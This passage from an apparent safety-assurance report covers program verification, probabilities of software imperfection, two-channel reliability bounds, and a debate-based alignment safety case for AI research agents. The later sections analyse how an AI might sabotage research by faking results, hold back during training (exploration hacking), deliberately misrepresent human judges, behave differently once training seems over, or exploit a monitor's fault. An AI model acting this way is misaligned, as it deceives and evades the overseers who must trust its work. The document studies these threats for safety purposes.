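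Paulson considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing completely unnecessary. Even the seL4 developers run tests. Klein also told Paulson that researchers had found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified compiler. That is a good sign for the verified parts, but a compiler is another favourable case for proof because its inputs and outputs are both text.

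### Does the argument refute itself?

Some critics go further and claim that Fetzer's argument undermines itself, like an argument against a rule of inference that uses the same rule. One version of the objection is that Fetzer reached his conclusion about physical computers by reasoning, without running any. If reasoning can't establish anything about physical things, it can't establish his conclusion either.

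Fetzer has a fair answer to this version. Our experience that machines break supports his third premise, that knowledge of physical processes is never certain. His conclusion is also about what proofs can do, and does not predict how any particular computer will behave.

Another version is harder for Fetzer to answer. We check arguments with brains and computers, which are physical and can go wrong. If the mere possibility of a physical fault made verification impossible, we could not verify a theorem in pure mathematics, or Fetzer's own argument. This counts against the strong conclusion, but someone who holds the weak one can agree that checking a proof depends on brains and computers working properly.

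Ladkin offers a much shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and a specification can be so weak that it is true whatever happens. One trivial step then proves that any program meets it, including one running on a real computer. So verification is possible, and Ladkin thinks Fetzer went wrong by leaving specifications out of his argument.

This refutes the claim that no proof can apply to a real program. But a specification that allows everything is useless for safety. A useful one has to rule out something that could physically happen, such as a train moving off with its doors open. To prove that this will not happen, engineers need at least one premise about the physical world, for example that the door sensors work. No proof can remove the need for such a premise, though engineers may be able to derive it from other physical premises, such as assumptions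 about the sensors' parts.

None of the replies therefore refutes Fetzer's weak conclusion, and most of his opponents accepted it. His strong conclusion fails because people have good reason to rely on conditional knowledge of computers, as they do in the rest of engineering. An assessor who wants to rely on a proof has to find separate support for its premises, and Rushby proposes expressing the remaining doubt as a probability.

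## The view that a proof raises the probability of safety

Safety targets are usually probabilities, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but a proof about a program contains no probabilities. In 2000, Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, suggested connecting the two through the probability that the program is perfect. An assessor who has studied a simple program and the proof about it can judge this probability, even though they may not want to call the program perfect.

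"Perfect" here means that the program will never fail, however long people use it. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, distinguishes this from correctness. A program is correct if it meets its specification, but it is perfect only if the specification also correctly describes what the program should do. Smith's program that splits 14 into 1 and 14 is correct but not perfect.

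### From perfection to a probability of failure

The probability of imperfection is an assessor's probability that the program contains any fault that could ever make it fail. To relate this to the chance of a failure on the next demand, split that chance into two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The first product is zero, because a perfect program does not fail. Nobody may know how often an imperfect program fails, but P(fails | imperfect) cannot be more than 1. Therefore

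P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

A proof supports a claim of this kind more naturally than it supports a failure rate. Software fails when it receives an input that triggers a fault, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arrive. A proof can show that no such inputs exist. But if the proof has missed a fault, it doesn't show whether the fault affects one input in ten or one in a billion.

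Rushby finds the same difficulty in the rules for civil aircraft. Under the 1992 edition of DO-178, developers had to meet 57 objectives for software that could cause a "major" failure, 65 for a "hazardous" one and 66 for a "catastrophic" one. The corresponding targets are roughly 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Each extra check plausibly raises the probability that the software has no faults at all, but it is hard to see why eight more objectives should make failures a hundred times rarer.

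If an assessor gives a program a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that it fails on the next demand is at most 1%. This is a weak bound, which a few hundred tests without a failure could also have shown. But the probability that the program ever fails, over any number of demands, is also at most 1%.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show how much this matters over a long service life. They imagine a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. Suppose a critical program fails on one flight in ten million, a rate that would take about 30 million clean test flights to demonstrate. The chance that the whole fleet retires without such a failure is then

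(1 − 10⁻⁷)^3,600,000 ≈ 70%.

An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, without knowing how often it would fail if it were imperfect. For a model of car that makes three billion trips, even a failure rate of one in a billion trips leaves only a 5% chance of no failures. A reactor's protection system, by contrast, might face only 60 demands in 30 years. If it fails on one demand in a thousand, a rate that tests can demonstrate, it has a 94% chance of handling all 60.

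Someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect still has no idea how bad it would be if it is not. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the fault. They therefore recommend realistic testing even for a program that is very probably perfect.

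### Two channels

The idea is more useful when a simple system backs up a complicated one. It came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought one could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the target was a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and one might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

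Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two such channels to find how often both fail together, for the same reason as with separately written versions of a program. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together on one demand in a million. But both face the same demand, so they fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

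Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using a failure rate for the complicated channel, A, and a probability of imperfection for the simple channel, B. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B,

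where p_A is A's probability of failure on demand and p_B is B's probability of imperfection.

Multiplication is valid here because imperfection is a property of the program. If A fails, the demand was probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail too if it has faults. But the difficulty of a demand does not affect whether B's programmers left a fault in the program. The bound also covers the worst case, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

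Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. The first urn holds a ball for each demand the system could face, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for each program that a comparable team might have written for B, and the ball is black if the program is flawed. Someone draws one ball from each urn. The draws are independent, so the probability that both balls are black is the product of the two separate probabilities.

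The independence would be harder to defend if channel A were an AI model that can plan and channel B were a verified monitor that blocks harmful actions. A model that misbehaves only after finding a fault in the monitor would fail more often with an imperfect monitor than with a perfect one. The assessor could then no longer multiply the two probabilities and would have to rely on p_B alone.

### Rushby's budget for doubts about a proof

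To give a figure for p_B, the assessor has to consider how a formally verified program could still be imperfect. Rushby lists these possibilities:

- The developers have misunderstood what the system needs to do.
- The specification contradicts itself, so that any statement follows from it, including that the program is safe.
- The specification is consistent but does not express what its writers meant.
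- The verification has gaps, for example because somebody translated the verified design into code by hand.
- The theorem prover is unsound and can accept a false theorem.

Developers can rule out contradictions by constructing an example that satisfies all the axioms. Of the remaining doubts about the verification itself, Rushby worries most about specifications that do not mean what their writers intended. When people ran automatic checks on a number of specifications written in the notation Z, some of them for industrial projects, most turned out to contain flaws. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it, and by checking that statements that ought to be false have counterexamples. He worries least about the prover, since he knew of no false theorem that had gone unnoticed and found its way into other work. (The record of errors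 in provers comes up later in the report.)

Rushby then works through an example. If channel A fails on one demand in 10,000 and the assessor wants a balanced case, B's probability of imperfection should also be about one in 10,000. The pair then fails with a probability of at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

He assigns about 10⁻⁵ of B's share to an unsound prover and splits the rest evenly between wrong specifications and gaps, roughly 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ each.

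He thinks careful work can bring each of those two doubts down to the order of 10⁻⁴. With the 10⁻⁵ for the prover, the total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget. A factor of two hardly matters in an estimate this rough. The sum is more useful for showing where the effort should go, because even a flawless prover would reduce the total by only about 5%.

Rushby sees this view as a measured response to Fetzer, whose objections resemble those on the list. Engineers should take doubts about a proof seriously, but they can reduce them until they are small enough for the system in question, rather than eliminate them all.

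The budget contains nothing for misunderstood requirements, such as the failure to account for the moon at Thule, although Rushby believes that these cause most failures of safety-critical systems. He leaves them out because a simple backup channel takes its requirements straight from the safety case, so a mistake in them would undermine the approval of the whole system. That is a good reason to count the doubt elsewhere, but it must still be counted.

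### Doubts that affect both channels

Littlewood and Rushby later added such a term. Let C be the assessor's probability that something is wrong that affects both channels, such as a mistaken requirement or a faulty sensor they share. To be cautious, they assume that both channels then fail on every demand. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵ and Rushby's figures for the channels, this is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁸, or about 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. The shared doubt accounts for 99.9% of the total and makes the limit a thousand times higher than the product alone. Making the proof ten times as trustworthy would lower the total by less than 0.1%.

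Littlewood and Rushby's own example uses much weaker channels. A fails on one demand in a thousand, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is again 10⁻⁵. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, only twice as high as before, although the product of A's and B's figures is a thousand times larger. With a shared doubt of this size, being more than 99% sure that B is perfect adds little.

They take 10⁻⁵ from British nuclear practice, which advises against claiming a lower probability for faults common to several channels. They think an assessor might justify 10⁻⁷ for the shared faults alone in a well-designed system, but that would still be ten times the product of Rushby's two figures.

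An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how such a fault can arise. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The two computers that controlled the fuel pumps had known faults but met the minimum requirements for flight, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and was designed to raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored this alarm unless both pump computers had failed. A proof that the device measured fuel correctly would therefore not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby describe the incident as essentially a common-cause failure.

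Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the problem is much harder than the developers realised, in which case both figures are 10⁻². Otherwise both are practically zero. On average, each figure is 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the averages gives 10⁻⁸. But the correct answer is 1% × 10⁻² × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times higher.

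In 2013, Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found limits that hold no matter how the beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of these results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. This conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the beliefs is wrong, which has a probability of at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

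The result, however, sets no limit on how often the pair fails in the remaining 15% of cases. If the pair always failed in those cases, the assessor's overall probability of failure would be 15%, which no regulator would accept for a reactor. The assessor therefore still needs some reason to think that the system would be tolerable if one of the beliefs were wrong.

### How a proof makes tests more informative

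Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing only a 9% chance (1,000/11,000) of running for another 10,000 without failing, if the assessor knows nothing else about it. An assessor who also has a proof can start with more confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for this situation, conservative Bayesian inference, and credits it partly to Strigini and Povyakalo.

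Suppose the proof and other evidence make the assessor 95% sure that the software is perfect. If it isn't, it fails at some unknown rate of λ per hour. After t clean hours, the chance of a further s clean hours is

(0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λ(t + s))) / (0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λt)).

The method is conservative because the assessor uses whichever value of λ makes this chance smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because tests would probably have exposed the fault if λ were high, and the fault would probably not appear in the next s hours if λ were extremely low. After 1,000 clean hours, the worst value gives a chance of about 96% for the next 10,000, compared with 9% for the assessor who had no proof.

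Most of this confidence comes from the proof, since the assessor was 95% sure of a clean record before any testing. The tests add more to confidence about shorter periods of operation. For the next 100 hours, the worst-case confidence is 99.8%, so the tests have cut the doubt from 5% to about 0.2%.

The method also makes gradual exposure more useful. On the first day of service, a manufacturer needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. Bloomfield and Rushby report that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for this, after which each period without failure supports confidence in the next. However many periods follow, the chance that the software ever fails stays at or below 5% if the original 95% confidence was justified.

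But even with a proof of this quality, testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets. For a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in the next ten hours, the assessor without a proof needed ten billion hours of testing without a failure. With 95% confidence in perfection, the assessor still needs about 190 million hours under the worst-case calculation, which would take more than 20,000 years on one unit.

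Zhao and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even an unlimited number of tests without a failure does not make the assessor more confident that the software is perfect. The same results could come from a program that has a fault but hardly ever fails, and the assessor cannot tell it from a perfect program by testing.

They suggest claiming "quasi-perfection" instead, which means a failure probability below some tiny value ε. A reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in its life has roughly a 99% chance of handling them all if ε is 10⁻⁴. This is easier to support by testing, but it gives a weaker limit for two channels. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit is

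ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

If ε is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is small, this limit is about 10⁻⁴ or higher, however good A is. It therefore cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁸, even if the pair is that reliable.

### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" if it supports the same claim in several ways, for example by proof and by testing. As with two channels, if one leg is faulty, the other may still be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. If tests leave 5% doubt, an analysis of the code leaves 10%, and the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%.

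The doubts about the two legs of a safety argument are often not independent, because both legs can rest on the same specification. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong. If it is right, a proof leaves a further 1% doubt and tests leave 4%. The proof alone then leaves about 2% doubt in total, and the tests alone about 5%. Because both legs fail if the specification is wrong, the combined doubt is just over 1%, not the 0.1% given by multiplying the two totals. Adding the tests therefore halves the doubt left by the proof, rather than reducing it by a factor of twenty.

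Bayes' theorem gives a more general reason why a second leg can disappoint. Write E₁ for the evidence from the first leg, E₂ for the evidence from the second, and C now for the claim. Then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left-hand side is the factor by which the second leg raises confidence. It cannot be more than 1/P(E₂ | E₁), because the numerator on the right is at most 1. If a proof has made the assessor 99% sure that the tests will succeed, their success can raise confidence by at most about 1%, say from 98% to 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should look for a second kind of evidence whose success would be surprising given only the first. More tests of the same kind rarely meet this condition.

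Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to study the combination of testing and formal verification. Such a network is a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar network for testing. In their example, an incorrect system still passes its tests a third of the time, partly because the results are judged against a specification that may itself be wrong. The figure falls to 13% if developers have to show that the specification is testable before they begin. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the inputs are "plucked from the air", and use the network only to show which dependencies matter.

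### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have built these ideas into Assurance 2.0, a method for whole assurance cases. As in their 2020 proposal, each step should be deductive. To achieve this, the developers attach a side-claim to a step, stating what must hold for the step to work. If they divide a safety claim into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the case also covers combinations of hazards. In Rushby's older three-hazard example, this was the axiom that a reviewer could easily overlook.

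When developers add evidence to the case, they first claim only what they measured, and then argue separately for what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning aircraft than in their engines. The count covered only aircraft that had come back, and most aircraft hit in the engine had not. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were no holes, even though the count seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

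The finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that the developers have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Anyone who has a doubt attaches it to the case as a "defeater", and somebody then has to investigate it. If the doubt is justified, the developers change the argument or the system. If not, they record why, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. They may leave a doubt unresolved if the risk is small enough, but they have to keep track of the total risk, since ten minor warnings from a code analyser might be acceptable but a hundred would not be.

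Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, but it depends on what people can think of. Since some doubt always remains, Bloomfield and Rushby also want to estimate how much confidence a case justifies.

Their earlier calculation multiplied the confidence in every part of the argument. For a large case this always gave a very low figure, whatever the shape of the argument. In December 2025, they replaced it with a method in which the calculation depends on why a claim has several parts:

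- If the parts are independent ways of showing the same thing, the assessor multiplies the doubts.
- If the parts cover separate situations, the assessor averages the confidence in them, weighted by how much of the risk belongs to each.
- If each part relies on the ones before it, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each, given that the earlier parts hold.

Confidence in a whole argument depends heavily on the rule used to combine confidence in its parts. For three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, multiplying the doubts gives an overall confidence of 99.7%, a plain average gives 85%, and the cautious method of adding the doubts gives 55%. For the company that promises to take an AI system offline within seven days, Bloomfield and Rushby choose to add the doubts, because nobody can revise a safety case in response to an undetected attack. Barrett and colleagues had estimated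 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in removal, which multiply to 22% for the promise as a whole.

The averaging rule is easy to misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a system with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. This figure is sensible when the system faces just one of these situations. But the probability that the system is safe in all of them can be at most 80%, because it cannot exceed the probability that the system is safe in the most doubtful one.

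The rule for independent evidence can also understate confidence. In the example about unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by their 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are different enough, which gives 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. But the tests still support the conclusion if the side-claim is false, and counting 95% confidence in that case gives about 99% overall.

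Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve earlier ways of quantifying confidence and found that each could give implausible results. They object, for example, that if a claim has twenty parts, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 10%, the average is still almost 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging every part of the argument to be true, so they would already have rejected a case with such a weak part. This deals with a part at 10%, but a part at 80% might pass the first review and then be hidden by the high average.

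### Can anyone test a probability of imperfection?

All these calculations need a probability that the software is perfect, and critics can object that nobody can check this figure. Testing can check a failure rate of one in a thousand, but a one in 10,000 probability of imperfection concerns a single program that either has a fault or does not. That probability can be read as the share of faulty programs among all those that comparable teams might have written, but these programs are hypothetical, and the share may depend on which teams count as comparable.

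Bertolino and Strigini take this seriously, although they favour claims of perfection in principle. They would want to know how often similar proofs about similar programs have missed a fault, and they wrote in 1998 that nobody was collecting such statistics. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 comparable verified programs, all without a fault. Each program would also need long use before anyone could be reasonably sure it was free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby conceded in 2012 that nobody yet had experience in assessing such probabilities and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

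One reply is that the probability of imperfection often doesn't need to be so small. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a 1% chance is enough, and supporting that figure would take about 300 programs instead of 30,000. For the airliner fleet, 90% confidence in perfection was better than a failure rate of one in ten million. Bertolino and Strigini think confidence above 90% is plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, but they consider even moderate confidence very hard to justify for most other software.

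Littlewood and Rushby also support low probabilities of imperfection with the record of aircraft software developed to the strictest standard, which has flown for many years with very few critical failures. That record is encouraging, but rare faults would produce much the same one, so Zhao and colleagues' worst case applies. The software also went through reviews and extensive tests, so its success does not show what a proof would contribute by itself.

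Others defend the numbers because they state a judgement that somebody has to make anyway. Regulators who approve an airliner have in effect decided that its software is probably free of dangerous faults, whether or not they write down a probability. Bertolino and Strigini note that the aviation rules require assurance that catastrophic failures are unlikely over the life of a fleet, but not an estimate of the chance that software will cause one. If the figure is explicit, colleagues can at least ask where it came from and how the conclusion would change if it were ten times worse.

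Bloomfield and Rushby give one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small.

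A probability of imperfection is most dangerous to rely on when it is very small and rests only on judgement. An assessor who estimates 10⁻² can check it against the record of other verified programs, if someone has kept one. Nobody has enough verified programs to check 10⁻⁶ this way. Rushby thought some single-channel systems might require that figure, but he left open whether anyone could assess it credibly.

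## The view that theory should be joined to experiments on AI training

An assessor may hope that a short program is perfect, but cannot hope this of a large neural network, because AI models make mistakes every day. Nobody knows how to prove useful safety properties of the largest models, so some researchers want to prove theorems about the training process instead, whose rules are short because people wrote them. If a theorem shows that an AI model can earn the highest reward only by behaving well, and experiments show that the model earns close to the highest reward, these results together support the claim that the model mostly behaves well.

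The main example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI model is honest enough to do research inside an AI company. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that good enough performance in training implies that the model approximately does what its developers intend.

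### Debate as a game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that AI models could learn to be honest by debating each other. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

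A weak judge can use a debate to settle a hard question, such as how many primes there are below 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but a model called Alice claims there are 169. The judge asks her to split the count at 500. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 169, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about ten rounds, a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds, although there are more than 10³⁰ numbers in the range.

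Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, for which the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the question (for example, as its square or cube). If one AI model can present evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two competing models and a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

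The proof is short. Alice can win if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. Complexity theorists already knew how to write every problem in PSPACE as an alternating chain of this kind.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy and say that debate needs extensive testing. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing models chose the pixels.

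The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this by the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, this number must grow at least as fast as log n, though log n grows very slowly.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the debate about primes because he could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Now let x be the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. Both players can quickly check that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying, but he has to say which interval contains a factor, and he can only guess. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments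 problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward is proportional to his error.

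If one of 100 parts is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each part a probability of 99%. Alice will almost certainly pick a true part, where Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01 percentage points. So she gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The main theorem has two halves. Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ is how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

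- An honest Alice who can answer every part of a sufficiently stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. He needs more computing than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts.

If Alice answers a share γ of the questions wrongly, her average reward is therefore at most about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). She could have earned 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, so a debater who maximises her reward has to keep γ small. But the difference can be tiny. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, answering 10% of the questions wrongly lowers Alice's average reward by only about 1/41,000 of the largest reward available in the final round. Training has to detect this difference among the other variation in her rewards.

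The sensitivity ρ depends on the argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single bad study overturns it, and ρ is 50. In a mathematical proof, every step has to be right, so ρ is as large as the number of steps. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument if its ρ is too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the rest.

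An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake. The safety case sketch relied on this protocol before its designers had published it.

### The safety case, claim by claim

In the sketch, an AI agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours and hands over a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues argue that this will not happen because the agent is good at debate, skill at debate implies honesty, the honesty lasts in deployment, and the company can tolerate the few errors that remain. The table sorts the main premises by the support they have or would need.

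| Claim | Premise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the game | Models with realistic computing power can play close to optimally | Theorem |
| | Training has stopped improving the models | Experiment |
| | Training can find near-optimal play in a realistic time | Open assumption (there is a theorem for much simpler games) |
| | The models do not hold back good strategies | Open assumption |
| Skill implies honesty | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Theorem |
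| | Small errors in the parts do not change the conclusion | Open assumption |
| | Examining every possible argument would find the truth | Open assumption, with some theoretical support |
| | Human judges make few systematic errors | Experiment where the answers are known, otherwise an open assumption |
| | The AI model that imitates the judges does so faithfully | Experiment |
| Honesty lasts in deployment | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Theorem for a perfect reward signal, plus experiment |
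| Some errors are tolerable | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Open assumption, based on expert analysis |
| | The agent cannot take that many in one run | Calculation, if separate runs cannot coordinate |

For the first claim, the largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model holds back during training. A model might never try a good counterargument, to avoid having training reinforce it. Its performance would then level off below the best possible play, and the developers might think training had finished. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, there were probably no strong replies left for Bob to find. But the test could mislead if Bob is still holding back, which is plausible because both debaters belong to the same system. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out.

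The second claim compares a debate with a much larger calculation that nobody could run. A real debate follows one path through all the arguments and counterarguments. The theorem connects its outcome to what judges would conclude if they examined every path, but even then they could reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a debater might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only one part would miss this, just as a logic checker did not detect the change of meaning in Graydon's Desert Bank. Some debate protocols catch such inconsistencies by cross-examination, but prover–estimator debate does not.

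Human judges also have biases that debaters could exploit. Developers can check judgements against known answers in mathematics, but judges may be less reliable on research questions that nobody has answered. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers would train another AI model to imitate it. This model could deliberately misrepresent what the humans would say, so the argument needs evidence that the model is honest or unable to deceive.

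For the third claim, the developers keep training the agent during deployment by subjecting its actions to debate and regularly updating it with the same rewards as before. They do this because a model may behave differently once it believes that training is over. If the reward signal is perfect, a known theorem limits how much worse the agent can do than an aligned one. The limit on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions raises it only tenfold. This limit isn't a reliable safeguard if one bad decision can cause a disaster before the next update.

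The fourth claim therefore requires that harm takes many bad actions. Suppose a run contains 200 decisions, the agent gets 1% of them wrong, and sabotage takes ten wrong decisions. A run contains two mistakes on average. If mistakes happen independently, ten or more occur in about one run in 25,000. But an agent that chooses when to make mistakes could make ten in one run and none in the next four, sabotaging one run in five with the same 1% error rate.

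To address this danger, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, reset the data centre so that errors cannot build up between runs, and have a separate checker debate the finished paper several times. They admit that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used where a few errors do matter. The sketch could still help with an earlier system that does safety research under tight restrictions, and researchers can use it to see which premises need work.

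### Do models learn what the theorems predict?

A theorem about a game describes the best strategies, but training may not find them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory of debate has mostly ignored this problem. It assumes debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas real models have to learn this from verdicts. They construct cases in which competing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

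Lechner and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts can do much more damage in debate than in comparable ordinary learning, where a model's error rate can eventually approach the rate of wrong feedback. In some debate problems, each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes, so the model's error rate may stay far above the judge's. This result assumes that the wrong verdicts come at the worst possible moments, so Buhl and colleagues may still be right that random errors in judgement average out over training. But the result makes it more important to show that the errors are random.

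One reply is to design games that reward honesty under weaker conditions. In the prover–estimator theorem, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to keep Bob adapted to her as she changes. The theorem also covers how she does on average over many questions, not on each one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems.

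In the protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. For example, if Alice says that two thirds of the studies support a claim, Bob picks one of these at random. If she is lying and no majority supports it, at least a quarter of the studies she cites do not support it, so he catches her with probability at least 1/4. After d rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d.

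If each claim has 99 parts, ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, this chance is 1/1,024. About 3,000 repetitions then give a 95% chance of catching a false claim, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) final parts. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask humans for their judgements and cannot examine how they reach them.

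Honesty is each player's best strategy in this game, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues say that such games are much easier to train in practice. This makes it more plausible that training finds honest play, but does not show that it will. The theorem still assumes that the human judgements at the end are correct.

Another reply is that the theorems give experimenters a definite quantity to measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their theorem sets a threshold for Alice's average reward. If her reward falls below it, training has failed to produce what the safety case requires. A high reward is harder to interpret, because she may have earned it against a weak Bob. The developers then have to train Bob further and see whether her reward drops.

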